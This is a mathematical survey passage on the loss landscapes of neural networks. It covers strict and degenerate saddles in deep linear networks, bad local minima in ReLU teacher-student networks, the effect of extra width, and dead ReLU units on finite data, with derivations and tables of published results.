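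The resulting guarantee is polynomial in $n$ and $1/v$, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. For $p=2$, 5,000 inputs in 100 dimensions, $v=0.01$ and a failure parameter of 0.1, the detailed version of the lemma guarantees a singular value of only about $10^{-47}$, and the loss bound divides by its square. The lemma also limits the number of features. With $d=100$ and $p=2$, the limit is 145, so the theorem covers at most 5,184 examples, only slightly more than the 5,050 that two layers can fit. Covering 60,000 examples requires $p=4$. This limit probably comes from the proof method, because simple counting would allow nearly 3,000 features at $p=2$.

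Ge and colleagues also prove a version without noise. It assumes directly that the $2p$-fold tensor powers of the inputs are linearly independent, but for some data sizes it needs more features, of order $d^{p+1}$ instead of $d^p$.

Their experiment goes well beyond the proven range. They projected the 60,000 MNIST images onto their 100 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. A two-layer network could then fit arbitrary labels on less than a tenth of the images. With 750 random squared features and 3,000 hidden units, Adam reached a very low training loss. It did about as well when random digits replaced the labels, which is the harder test, as in the two-layer runs.

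Two features of the set-up made the task easier. The network had 2.25 million trained weights, or 37.5 per label, and the added noise was large enough to separate similar images considerably. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 100 coordinates, which gives a typical length of 0.5, while the images had length at most 1.

Training the first layer too would break the guarantee. If all the $r_i$ are zero and $p\ge2$, the output is zero and depends on small changes in the $r_i$ only through terms of degree four or higher. The gradient and Hessian of the loss are therefore zero whatever the labels, so this is an exact second-order stationary point with the same loss as a network that always outputs zero.

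The table collects the results. "Exact" in the fifth column means that the theorem covers only points where the gradient is exactly zero.

| Result | Hidden units | Output signs | Data and loss | Small gradient needed? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, two layers | $m\ge2d+2$ | half $+1$, half $-1$ | $\sigma>0$ | no | loss at most $nd\varepsilon^2/(4\sigma^2)$ |
| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, two signs | $m\ge2d$ | at least $d$ of each | any data | yes, exact | local minima global, saddles strict |
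| Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, one sign | $m>d$ | all equal | teacher labels, Gaussian inputs | yes | loss bound linear in $\varepsilon_g$ and $\varepsilon_H$ |
| Du and Lee, wide | $m\ge d$ | all $+1$ | any data, convex loss, weight decay | yes, exact | local minima global, saddles strict |
| Du and Lee, narrow | $m<d$, $m(m+1)/2>n$ | all $+1$ | as above, plus a random term | yes, exact | the same, with probability 1 |
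| Arjevani and colleagues | $m\ge d$ | trained | any data, convex loss | not a test of single points | a path to near-minimal loss that never rises, but bad local minima possible |
| Martin and colleagues | above a threshold below $d$ | all equal | teacher labels, Gaussian inputs, weight decay | follows gradient flow | lowest penalised loss reached (not fully rigorous) |
| Ge and colleagues, three layers | $k=2\lceil\sqrt n\rceil$ features, $m\ge2k+2$ | half $+1$, half $-1$ | inputs with added noise | no | the two-layer bound, with features as inputs |

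## Linear networks with two layers and with more

Removing the activation altogether leaves a linear network. With $H$ weight matrices, its output is the vector $W_H\cdots W_2W_1x$, and the loss is

$$L=\frac1{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|W_H\cdots W_1x_j-y_j\|^2 ,$$

where each label $y_j$ may now be a vector with $k$ entries. Practitioners rarely use such networks, because a single matrix can compute anything they can. But the loss is still nonconvex in the weights, and here the claim about local minima comes apart from the claim about second-order stationary points. With two layers, both are true. With three or more, every local minimum is still global, but some exact second-order stationary points have high loss.

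### The classical results

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described the whole landscape for two layers, with as many outputs as inputs and no more hidden units than either. Take the best linear fit to the data, with no limit on its rank, and let $C=\sum_j\hat y_j\hat y_j^\top$, where $\hat y_j$ are its outputs. Baldi and Hornik assume that $\sum_jx_jx_j^\top$ is invertible and that $C$ is invertible with distinct eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\dots$ At every stationary point, the network then computes the best linear fit followed by a projection onto some set $S$ of eigenvectors of $C$, with loss

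$$L=\frac1{2n}\Big(\sum_j\|y_j\|^2-\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i\Big).$$

A network with $m$ hidden units can keep at most $m$ eigenvectors. Keeping the $m$ with the largest eigenvalues gives the global minimum, and every other choice gives a saddle.

These saddles are all strict. Suppose the network keeps the eigenvector $u_j$ and omits $u_k$, although $\lambda_k>\lambda_j$. Rotating $u_j$ slightly, to the direction of $u_j+tu_k$, lowers the loss by

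$$\frac{t^2}{1+t^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_k-\lambda_j}{2n},$$

which is a second-order decrease. If the network keeps fewer than $m$ eigenvectors, there is room in the hidden layer for another one, and adding it also lowers the loss at second order. Baldi remarked in *Linear Learning* (1989) that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them.

Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the main features of this landscape carry over to several hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved part of this: for any depth and any layer widths, every local minimum is global, and every other stationary point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that there are at most as many outputs as inputs, that $\sum_jx_jx_j^\top$ and $\sum_jx_jy_j^\top$ have full rank, and that $C$ has distinct eigenvalues. Noisy data with enough examples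 almost always satisfy the rank and eigenvalue conditions.

Later work weakened the assumptions. Sun and colleagues state a version that requires only that the inputs span the input space and the labels span the output space. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, allow any differentiable convex loss if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output. If the loss is not differentiable, bad local minima can appear. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) show in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* that such minima also appear for most data sets once the activation is even slightly nonlinear.

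Kawaguchi's proof shows why depth does not create bad local minima. Suppose the product $W_H\cdots W_1$ at a local minimum has lower rank than the layer widths allow. Arbitrarily small changes to the weights can then raise the rank to its maximum without changing the loss. A point close enough to a local minimum, with the same loss, is also a local minimum. At maximal rank, every local minimum is global, so the original point is a global minimum too. The argument uses the loss throughout a neighbourhood of the point, whereas the second-order conditions use only derivatives at the point.

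### A degenerate saddle with three weights

The smallest three-layer linear network has the loss

$$L(u,v,w)=\tfrac12(uvw-1)^2 .$$

The loss $\tfrac12(uvw-1)^2$ has gradient $(uvw-1)\,(vw,\;uw,\;uv)$. The second derivative in $u$ is $v^2w^2$, the mixed derivative in $u$ and $v$ is $2uvw^2-w$, and the others follow by symmetry. The gradient and the whole Hessian are zero at the origin, so the origin is an exact second-order stationary point, and therefore an approximate one at every tolerance. The loss there is ½, while the minimum is zero, attained for example at $u=v=w=1$.

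The origin isn't a local minimum, because along $u=v=w=t$ the loss is

$$\tfrac12-t^3+\tfrac12t^6 ,$$

which falls as $t$ increases from zero. The fall is slow at first. At $t=0.1$ the loss has dropped by only 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the two-weight loss along $u=v=t$.

In Kawaguchi's argument, moving $u$ away from zero, with $v=w=0$, leaves the loss at ½. The Hessian there has eigenvalues $u$, $-u$ and 0, so the loss has a direction of negative curvature. Such points lie arbitrarily close to the origin and have the same loss as the origin, so the origin can't be a local minimum. All the other saddles of this loss lie on the three coordinate axes and are strict, but their negative curvature tends to zero as they approach the origin.

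When all the weights of a linear network with at least three layers are zero, the Hessian of the loss is zero, whatever the network's width. Testing third derivatives would rule out this point for three layers, but with $H$ layers, all the non-constant terms of the loss around the origin have degree $H$ or higher. So no test that uses derivatives only up to a fixed order is enough for every depth.

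### Which saddles are degenerate

Achour and colleagues classified all stationary points under Kawaguchi's data conditions. Let $r$ be the rank of the product $W_H\cdots W_1$ and $p$ the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output. As in the two-layer case, each stationary point keeps a set $S$ of $r$ eigenvectors of $C$.

- If $S$ doesn't consist of the eigenvectors with the $r$ largest eigenvalues, the point is a strict saddle.
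- If it does, and $r=p$, the point is a global minimum.
- If it does, and $r<p$, the point is a saddle with the lowest loss that any linear map of rank $r$ can reach. It may be strict or degenerate.

In the last case, the saddle is degenerate exactly when, for every pair of layers $i>j$, at least one of the products

$$W_{i-1}\cdots W_{j+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_{j-1}\cdots W_1\Big(\sum_l x_ly_l^\top\Big)W_H\cdots W_{i+1}$$

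has rank $r$. (An empty product counts as the identity matrix.) Neither product can have lower rank than that. If both have higher rank for some pair, changing just those two layers adds a new direction to the linear map and lowers the loss at second order. If no pair of layers allows this, at least three layers have to change together, and the decrease is of third order or higher.

A network with three $2\times2$ matrices and two examples shows the difference. Let the inputs be $e_1$ and $e_2$, with labels $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that $C$ has eigenvalues 9 and 1. Choose diagonal weight matrices

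$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&q\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The network computes the same function for every $q$. It fits the first label and outputs zero for the second, which gives a loss of 0.25. When $q=1$, setting the lower-right entries of $W_1$ and $W_3$ to $t$ adds $t^2$ to the second output, so the saddle is strict. When $q=0$, the second output stays at zero unless all three lower-right entries change, so the saddle is degenerate.

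The classification also restricts the loss at a second-order stationary point, which in this example must be 2.5 (rank 0), 0.25 (rank 1) or 0. A stationary point that fits only the second label has loss 2.25 and is always a strict saddle. In general, degenerate saddles have $p$ possible loss values, one for each rank below $p$, and Achour and colleagues prove that all of them occur in every network with at least three layers.

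A two-layer network has only one pair to check. The first product is the identity and the second is $\sum_lx_ly_l^\top$. Both have rank at least $p$, so no saddle is degenerate, which recovers the two-layer result.

### The Hessian without the gradient

For squared activation with fixed output weights of both signs and enough units, a nearly positive semidefinite Hessian bounds the loss without any condition on the gradient. This fails for the two-weight linear loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, even though all its saddles are strict. At $u=10$, $v=0$, the loss is ½ and the Hessian is

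$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&100\end{pmatrix},$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is about $-0.01$. For large $u$, with $v$ still zero, the smallest eigenvalue is about $-1/u^2$, so points with loss ½ satisfy any curvature tolerance once $u$ is large enough.

At such a point, the curvature is negative only in directions that change both weights. But a change in $v$ alters the output by ten times the size of that change, and the square of the output change adds positive curvature. The direction of most negative curvature is therefore almost entirely along $u$, and changing $u$ alone does not affect the output.

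The gradient at this point is $(0,-10)$, so a small-gradient condition excludes the point. Training would not stop there either, since increasing $v$ by 0.1 brings the loss to zero. The opening section showed that the gradient and curvature conditions together force a low loss for this loss function.

So when both layers are trained, the Hessian alone may not bound the loss. Spare hidden units can restore the bound, as they did for squared activation. Let $G=\frac1n\sum_j\delta_jx_j^\top$, where $\delta_j$ is now the vector of residuals on example $j$, and choose unit vectors $a$ and $b$ with $a^\top Gb=\|G\|$. If $m\ge d+k$, there are a unit vector $z$ and a number $c$ such that

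$$W_1^\top z=cb,\qquad W_2z=ca ,$$

because these are $d+k$ linear equations in $m+1$ unknowns. Add $t\,az^\top$ to $W_2$ and subtract $t\,zb^\top$ from $W_1$. The terms of order $t$ in the product $W_2W_1$ cancel, and the product changes by exactly $-t^2ab^\top$. The loss therefore has curvature $-\|G\|$ in this direction. If no Hessian eigenvalue is below $-\varepsilon$, then $\|G\|\le\varepsilon$, and the excess loss is at most

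$$\frac{\min(d,k)\,\varepsilon^2}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\frac1n\sum_jx_jx_j^\top$. For one input and one output, two hidden units are enough. The failure at $u=10$, $v=0$ thus comes from training both layers of a network with no spare unit.

### Slow escape from small weights

Degenerate saddles matter most when training starts from very small weights. Suppose all $H$ weights in the loss $\tfrac12(w_1\cdots w_H-1)^2$ start at the same small value $\alpha$. Under gradient flow they stay equal, and near the origin their shared value $w$ grows at a rate of about $w^{H-1}$. This growth is exponential with two weights, but with three or more, the growth rate relative to $w$ is about $w^{H-2}$, which is tiny while the weights are small. The table gives the time until the weights reach ½.

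| Number of weights | Start at $\alpha=0.01$ | Start at $\alpha=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

Wider networks behave similarly. Jacot and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, find escape times of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ for two layers and $\alpha^{-(H-2)}$ for $H > 2$ layers. They also show that gradient flow from tiny random weights leaves the origin along a path that a network with one unit per layer could follow. This holds with probability 1 for up to three layers and at least ½ for deeper networks.

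The delay depends more on how many layers start with small weights than on depth itself. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives the same logarithmic and power-law escape times for networks with smooth activations such as tanh, with $H$ replaced by the number of layers that start at the small scale. If only one layer starts small, the escape time doesn't grow as that layer's initial weights shrink. The result requires the labels to have some linear correlation with the inputs.

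In wide linear networks, gradient descent from ordinary starting weights can avoid degenerate saddles. Achour and colleagues re-examined an earlier proof that gradient descent reaches a global minimum in wide deep linear networks with Xavier initialisation, a standard random start scaled to the layer widths. In that proof, the product $W_H\cdots W_2$ keeps full rank at every step with high probability, so by Achour and colleagues' classification gradient descent never meets a degenerate saddle. This requires the width of the hidden layers to grow at least in proportion to the number of layers. For networks with one unit per layer, they cite a proof that gradient descent from standard starts can take exponential time.

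### Does training still converge?

Gradient flow on a deep linear network always converges to a stationary point, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) explain in their survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. It almost surely avoids strict saddles, but the theorems that establish this don't cover degenerate saddles. Achour and colleagues leave open whether the set of starting points that lead to degenerate saddles can have positive volume.

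With three weights, gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ and $v^2-w^2$ constant, so it can converge to the origin only from the lines where $|u|=|v|=|w|$, which have zero volume. It does so from some points on these lines, such as $u=v=w=-1$, from which the weights shrink towards zero forever and the loss never falls below ½. Almost every other starting point leads to zero loss, though a run that starts near one of the lines leading to the origin may first spend a long time near the origin.

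Less is known about stochastic gradient descent. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves that it almost surely converges to the set of stationary points of a regularised squared loss. The result does not determine whether it ends at a minimum or a saddle. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a few studies in which stochastic gradient descent ended at degenerate saddles in practice.

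Regularisation can make the problem worse. Adding weight decay $\tfrac\gamma2(u^2+v^2+w^2)$ to the three-weight loss changes the Hessian at the origin from zero to $\gamma$ times the identity. For any $\gamma>0$, the origin becomes a strict local minimum with loss ½, and training from any sufficiently small weights converges to it. The penalised loss at $u=v=w=1$ is $\tfrac32\gamma$, which is below ½ when $\gamma<\tfrac13$, so the origin is then a bad local minimum. With two weights, the Hessian's eigenvalues at the origin are $\gamma+1$ and $\gamma-1$, so the origin remains a strict saddle for every $\gamma<1$.

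## ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network

With linear networks, the exact claim fails only because of saddles. The ReLU brings back true bad local minima, even when the data and labels are as favourable as theorists can make them. The usual test case is a student network that learns to copy a teacher network of the same kind. The student has $m$ hidden units with weight vectors $w_i$, the teacher has $m^*$ units with fixed vectors $v_j$, and all output weights are $+1$. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss is the population loss

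$$L=\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(0,w_i^\top x)-\sum_{j=1}^{m^*}\max(0,v_j^\top x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The teacher vectors usually have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. When $m\ge m^*$, the lowest loss is zero, because the student can copy the teacher and set any spare units to zero. The inputs vary equally in every direction, and the supply of them is unlimited. So neither badly conditioned data nor labels that the network can't fit can explain a stationary point with high loss here.

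### A Hessian despite the kink

On a single input, the student's output has a kink wherever $w_i^\top x=0$. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths it out, because a small change in $w_i$ switches the unit on or off only for a thin wedge of inputs. The loss is a sum of terms of the form

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,w^\top x)\max(0,v^\top x)\big]=\frac{\|w\|\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

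where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU*, prove that this loss has a continuous Hessian wherever every student unit is nonzero. At a zero unit it does have a kink, like $|t|$ at $t=0$, because a unit's output is proportional to the length of its weight vector.

Write $\delta(x)$ for the residual on input $x$. If each $w_i$ moves in the direction $z_i$, the Hessian's quadratic form is

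$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\text{ on}}z_i^\top x\Big)^2\Big]+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i^\top R_iz_i,\qquad R_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|w_i\|}\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(x)\,xx^\top\,\big|\,w_i^\top x=0\big],$$

where the first sum runs over the units that are on for the input $x$. As with squared activation, any negative curvature comes from the residuals. But instead of one residual matrix $M$ for the whole network, each unit has its own matrix $R_i$, which averages only over inputs on the boundary where that unit switches on. (On a finite training set, as noted earlier, this source of negative curvature usually disappears.)

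### Bad minima at equal width

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof that this loss has bad local minima when the student and teacher have the same width, for every width from 6 to 20. It also proves this for students with one extra unit when the teacher has 8 units or between 10 and 19. The results hold for any input dimension of at least $m^*$. In high dimension, almost every random teacher of these widths also has such minima, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular and the minima persist under small changes to the teacher.

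Nobody has a formula for these minima at a given width, so the proof starts from a point that gradient descent found numerically. Suppose the gradient there has length at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is $\lambda>0$, and the third derivative in any direction is at most $B$ nearby. Then at distance $t$ from the point, the loss exceeds its value at the point by at least

$$\frac{\lambda t^2}{2}-\varepsilon t-\frac{Bt^3}{6}.$$

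For a tiny $\varepsilon$, this becomes positive once $t$ is slightly above $2\varepsilon/\lambda$. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on a small sphere than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside. For six units, the sphere's radius was about $10^{-7}$ and the loss at its centre was about 0.025. The loss can't fall to zero over such a short distance, so the local minimum is not global. Safran and Shamir checked these inequalities using guaranteed-precision arithmetic to exclude rounding errors.

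They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified bad minimum and averages over those runs.

| Teacher units | Trapped, equal width | Smallest eigenvalue | Loss | Trapped, one extra unit | Smallest eigenvalue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.021 |
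| 10 | 34.6% | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.1% | 0.0057 | 0.018 |
| 13 | 73% | 0.037 | 0.022 | 1.5% | 0.0015 | 0.038 |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.038 | 0.027 | 18% | 0.0055 | 0.031 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 0.038 | 0.031 | 49.1% | 0.0077 | 0.027 |

With six units, only three of 1,000 runs got stuck in a bad minimum, and with fewer than six, none did. With two or more extra units, no bad minima were found.

The networks trapped at bad minima were still good approximations of their teachers. For a teacher with 16 perpendicular units, the best constant prediction has a loss of about 2.7, a hundred times the average loss at the bad minima. But the claim that approximate second-order stationary points have near-optimal training error fails, because the loss stays at about 0.027 even at an exact stationary point with clearly positive curvature.

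### One unit pointing the wrong way

At the six-unit minimum, five student units lie close to five of the teacher vectors, each with a small component (0.31) along the sixth. The last student unit points away from the sixth teacher vector, with a component of $-0.60$ along it.

The other units adjust until they cancel the reversed unit's error and the gradient vanishes, which *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape of high-dimensional two-layer* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) calls compensation. The identity $\max(0,t)=\tfrac12|t|+\tfrac12t$ explains why this can work so well. A unit at $-v$ instead of $v$ contributes the correct $\tfrac12|v^\top x|$ and gets only the sign of the linear part wrong, so the network's output is too low by $v^\top x$. If each of the other units moves by $\tfrac2m v$, together they add back roughly $v^\top x$, since about half of them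 are on for any given input. The number of units that are on varies with the input, and this leaves an error that gives a loss of about $1/(2m)$.

Arjevani and Field (2021) use symmetry to obtain the exact leading terms in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They take $m=m^*=d$ and let the teacher vectors be the coordinate axes. Reordering the student units or the input coordinates doesn't change the loss. The student that copies the teacher has the identity as its weight matrix, which doesn't change when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. The bad minima keep much of this symmetry. With one reversed unit, the weight matrix doesn't change when the other $d-1$ units and their coordinates are reordered together, so it contains only five different numbers. This reduces the stationarity conditions from $d^2$ equations to five for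 any $d$.

The equations also make sense for fractional $d$, so Arjevani and Field can expand their solutions in powers of $1/\sqrt d$ and follow them as $d$ varies. The stationary points with one reversed unit change from saddles to minima at $d\approx5.71$, which fits Safran and Shamir's finding that bad minima begin at six units. For $d\ge9$, Arjevani and Field prove that several families of bad minima exist. The loss is about $0.30/d$ with one reversed unit, $0.59/d$ with two and $0.89/d$ with three. The other families have all or nearly all units reversed, and their loss tends to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1\pi\approx0.18$ instead of zero as $d$ grows.

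For large $d$, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is about $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$ at all these bad minima, the same as at the global minimum. They would pass even a test that required every eigenvalue to be above 0.05. So when student and teacher have equal width, no second-order test with a fixed tolerance can guarantee a loss below 0.18, however wide both are.

Gradient descent from standard random starts has never found the minima with loss near 0.18, which Arjevani (2023) calls hidden in *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. The loss at a typical start is much higher than 0.18 and grows in proportion to $d$, so starting at a lower loss can't be why training doesn't reach them. Arjevani shows that the curves of lowest loss leading out of hidden minima have different symmetries from those leading out of the minima that training finds. This difference comes from eigenvalue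 terms of order $1/\sqrt d$, but it does not yet explain why training doesn't reach the hidden minima.

### Adding one unit or two

Take a student at a bad minimum and split one unit $w_i$ into two, with weight vectors $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The output stays the same and the gradient is still zero. The two halves are on for the same inputs, so if one moves by $tz$ and the other by $-tz$, the squared term in the Hessian formula vanishes. Along this direction, for a unit vector $z$, the curvature is

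$$\frac{z^\top R_iz}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $R_i$ has a negative eigenvalue, the split turns the minimum into a strict saddle. The argument uses the same cancellation as the squared-activation proof, but needs only two units because their weight vectors are parallel.

Safran and colleagues prove that at least one unit can be split in this way if the original student is no wider than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most $m^*$. The trace of $R_i$ shows where these conditions come in:

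$$\operatorname{tr}R_i=\frac{d}{2\pi\|w_i\|}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\|w_j\|\sin\angle(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{j=1}^{m^*}\sin\angle(w_i,v_j)\Big).$$

If $w_i$ is the longest student vector, the two conditions ensure that the lengths of the others add up to at most $m^*-1$, so the first sum is at most $m^*-1$. The second sum is at least $m^*-1$, because the squared cosines of the angles between $w_i$ and the mutually perpendicular teacher vectors add up to at most 1. The trace is therefore at most zero, and it can be zero only if $w_i$ lies along a teacher vector or its opposite. Otherwise the trace is negative, so there is a negative eigenvalue.

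The condition on the lengths is an assumption, since the best bound that Safran and colleagues can prove for every local minimum is $m\,m^*$ rather than $m^*$. To test it, they ran gradient descent 500 times for each equal width from 6 to 100, with 100 further runs from very large weights. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, usually with a sum just below $m^*$. Every $R_i$ also had a negative eigenvalue, so splitting any unit of any of these minima would produce a saddle. (With smooth activations, duplicating a unit can instead preserve a bad minimum.)

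The theorem covers only points that come from splitting a unit, and Safran and colleagues acknowledge that a wider network may have new minima. Safran and Shamir had already certified such a minimum with eight teacher units and nine student units. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) follow two of the symmetric families as the student gets wider. The minima with every unit reversed become saddles with one extra unit. The family related to a single reversed unit still consists of minima with one extra unit when $d\ge8$, but becomes saddles with two. Less symmetric families may need more extra units to become saddles.

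How strong the new negative curvature is matters for the approximate claim. When one extra unit turns the fully reversed minima into saddles, the negative eigenvalue tends to

$$\frac14-\frac{1+\sqrt5}{4\pi}\approx-0.0075$$

as $d$ grows, while the loss stays near 0.18. For large enough $d$, a test with a curvature tolerance of 0.01 would still accept these points. In the family that needs two extra units, the curvature is much stronger, with a smallest eigenvalue of about $-0.12$ or lower.

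Huang and colleagues search directly for minima in the wider networks. They rewrite gradient flow as equations for the inner products among the student and teacher vectors, and sort the minima by the number of reversed student units. The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for each student width when the teacher has 17 units.

| Reversed student units | No extra unit | One extra unit | Two extra units |
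|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

At equal width, runs end at bad minima so often partly because bad minima far outnumber global ones. Arjevani and Field count 17 minima with one reversed unit, and 136 with two, for every global minimum. About eight times as many runs ended at a given global minimum as at a given minimum with one reversed unit.

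Adding one extra unit eliminates the minima with exactly one reversed unit, but not the families with more reversed units. According to Huang and colleagues, the remaining minima are new configurations that use the extra unit, rather than old minima with an idle unit added, so the splitting theorem does not apply to them. With two extra units, 36 of the 10,000 runs still ended at a bad minimum, a rate low enough that Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs could have missed it.

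These results seem to contradict Arjevani and Field, whose family of minima persists when the student has one extra unit. The certified minimum with eight teacher units and nine student units suggests that the two papers use different counts. At that minimum, two student units point against the same teacher vector, with components of $-0.19$ and $-0.49$ along it. Huang and colleagues would count two reversed units, although only one teacher vector is affected.

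The exact percentages need some caution. In a separate comparison of training methods at the same widths, Huang and colleagues report that gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64.18% of runs with one extra unit and only 77.50% with two. When they also trained the output weights, 99.48% of runs with two extra units reached it. Their equations for stationary points are exact, but they assume a particular block pattern in the inner products to classify the points, and they judge stability by numerical experiments rather than by proof.

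### Two units: every stationary point

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two student units and two teacher units, every stationary point at which both student units are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle with strictly negative curvature. The result holds when the teacher vectors have length 1 and form any angle $\alpha$ with $0<\alpha\le\pi/2$. This settles Tian's 2017 conjecture for acute and right angles.

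The proof shows that the student vectors lie in the span of the teacher vectors and at most one other direction. If either student vector lies outside the teacher plane, both must lie in the plane spanned by that other direction and the bisector of the teacher vectors, so only two-dimensional problems remain. At every saddle within the teacher plane, both student vectors lie on the line through the bisector. Student vectors outside the teacher plane are mirror images of each other across it.

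The most important saddle has both student units at the same point on the bisector. It is the best one-unit fit split into two equal halves, and its smallest Hessian eigenvalue is

$$-\frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{(\pi-\alpha/2)\cos(\alpha/2)+\sin(\alpha/2)} .$$

For perpendicular teacher vectors, the eigenvalue is about $-0.60$ and the loss is 0.089. At an angle of 10°, the eigenvalue is about $-0.056$, but the loss is about 0.00014 because a single unit can closely approximate two nearly parallel ones. For small angles $\alpha$, the eigenvalue is about $-\alpha/\pi$ and the loss is about $\alpha^3/(12\pi)$. The loss at this saddle is therefore very low when the curvature is weak, unlike at the fully reversed saddles.

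Training from small random weights usually passes close to this saddle. Li and colleagues show that the two student units first turn towards the bisector and grow, then separate, each moving towards a different teacher vector. Gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, whatever the size of the starting weights.

The classification concerns exact stationary points. The continuity argument from the opening section extends the guarantee to approximate ones in a bounded region where both weight vectors stay at least a fixed distance from zero, but it does not give a usable tolerance. The theorem cannot extend in general to student and teacher networks of equal width, because bad minima exist starting at six units.

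### Why extra width hasn't led to a general bound

With squared activation, any $d+1$ units of the same sign have a weight change that leaves the output unchanged to first order for every input, whatever their current weights. With the ReLU, such a change exists only if two student weight vectors lie on the same line through the origin. Otherwise each unit switches on at its own boundary, where no other unit can cancel its contribution to the change. Splitting a unit creates parallel weight vectors, but a wider student need not have them at other stationary points. Extra width therefore provably removes particular traps, but no theorem bounds this loss at every approximate second-order stationary point of a wider student.

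More is known about the loss near its global minima. Safran and colleagues show that it is strongly convex there when the student network has as many units as the teacher. When the student has more units, the loss is no longer convex there, because points with negative curvature lie arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which all units are nonzero. Near those minima, the loss can also exceed any fixed multiple of the squared gradient norm, so the usual proof of fast convergence fails.

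*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) proves a weaker inequality for a closely related network, whose units compute $\|w_i\|\,|w_i^\top x|$. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher and its loss $L$ is below a certain threshold, the gradient has length at least $\kappa L$, where neither $\kappa>0$ nor the threshold depends on the student's width. Below the threshold, any point with a gradient of length at most $\varepsilon$ therefore has loss at most $\varepsilon/\kappa$, whatever the curvature there. A global guarantee would also have to exclude approximate second-order stationary points with loss above the threshold. For plain ReLU units, the runs that ended at bad minima with 17 teacher units and 19 student units suggest that two extra units are not always enough to exclude such points.

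## ReLU networks on a finite training set

Averaging over Gaussian inputs smoothed out the kink in the ReLU, but averaging over a finite training set does not, and an even simpler failure appears. Suppose every hidden unit is off on every example, so that $w_i^\top x_j<0$ for all $i$ and $j$. The network then outputs zero on the whole training set, and still does after any small enough change to the weights. The loss is therefore constant nearby, at $\frac1{2n}\sum_jy_j^2$, the error of always predicting zero, and its gradient and Hessian are both zero. Such a point is an exact second-order stationary point at any width, even if other weights would fit every label.

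Without biases, turning a unit off on the whole training set requires a weight vector that has a negative inner product with every input. Such a vector exists for images with non-negative pixels, because a unit with only negative weights is off on all of them. If each unit also has a bias (a trainable constant added before the activation), a sufficiently negative bias turns the unit off on any finite training set. Adding layers doesn't prevent this. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) points out that one layer of dead units is enough to kill a whole network.

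These points are also numerous. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) covers networks of any depth with a trainable output bias and at least one layer whose activation is constant on an interval. If the target isn't constant, the local minima with the same loss as the best constant prediction form a set of dimension at least $p-1$, where $p$ is the number of weights, because only the output bias has to take a particular value.

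A random start rarely makes every unit dead. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, trained 50 units with biases on five examples with inputs between $-1$ and $0.7$. About 28% of all directions for a unit's weight and bias make it dead, meaning inactive on all five examples, so the chance that all 50 units start dead is about $10^{-28}$. Runs like this one still lose a good part of their width at the start, because a dead unit has zero gradient and gradient descent never revives it.

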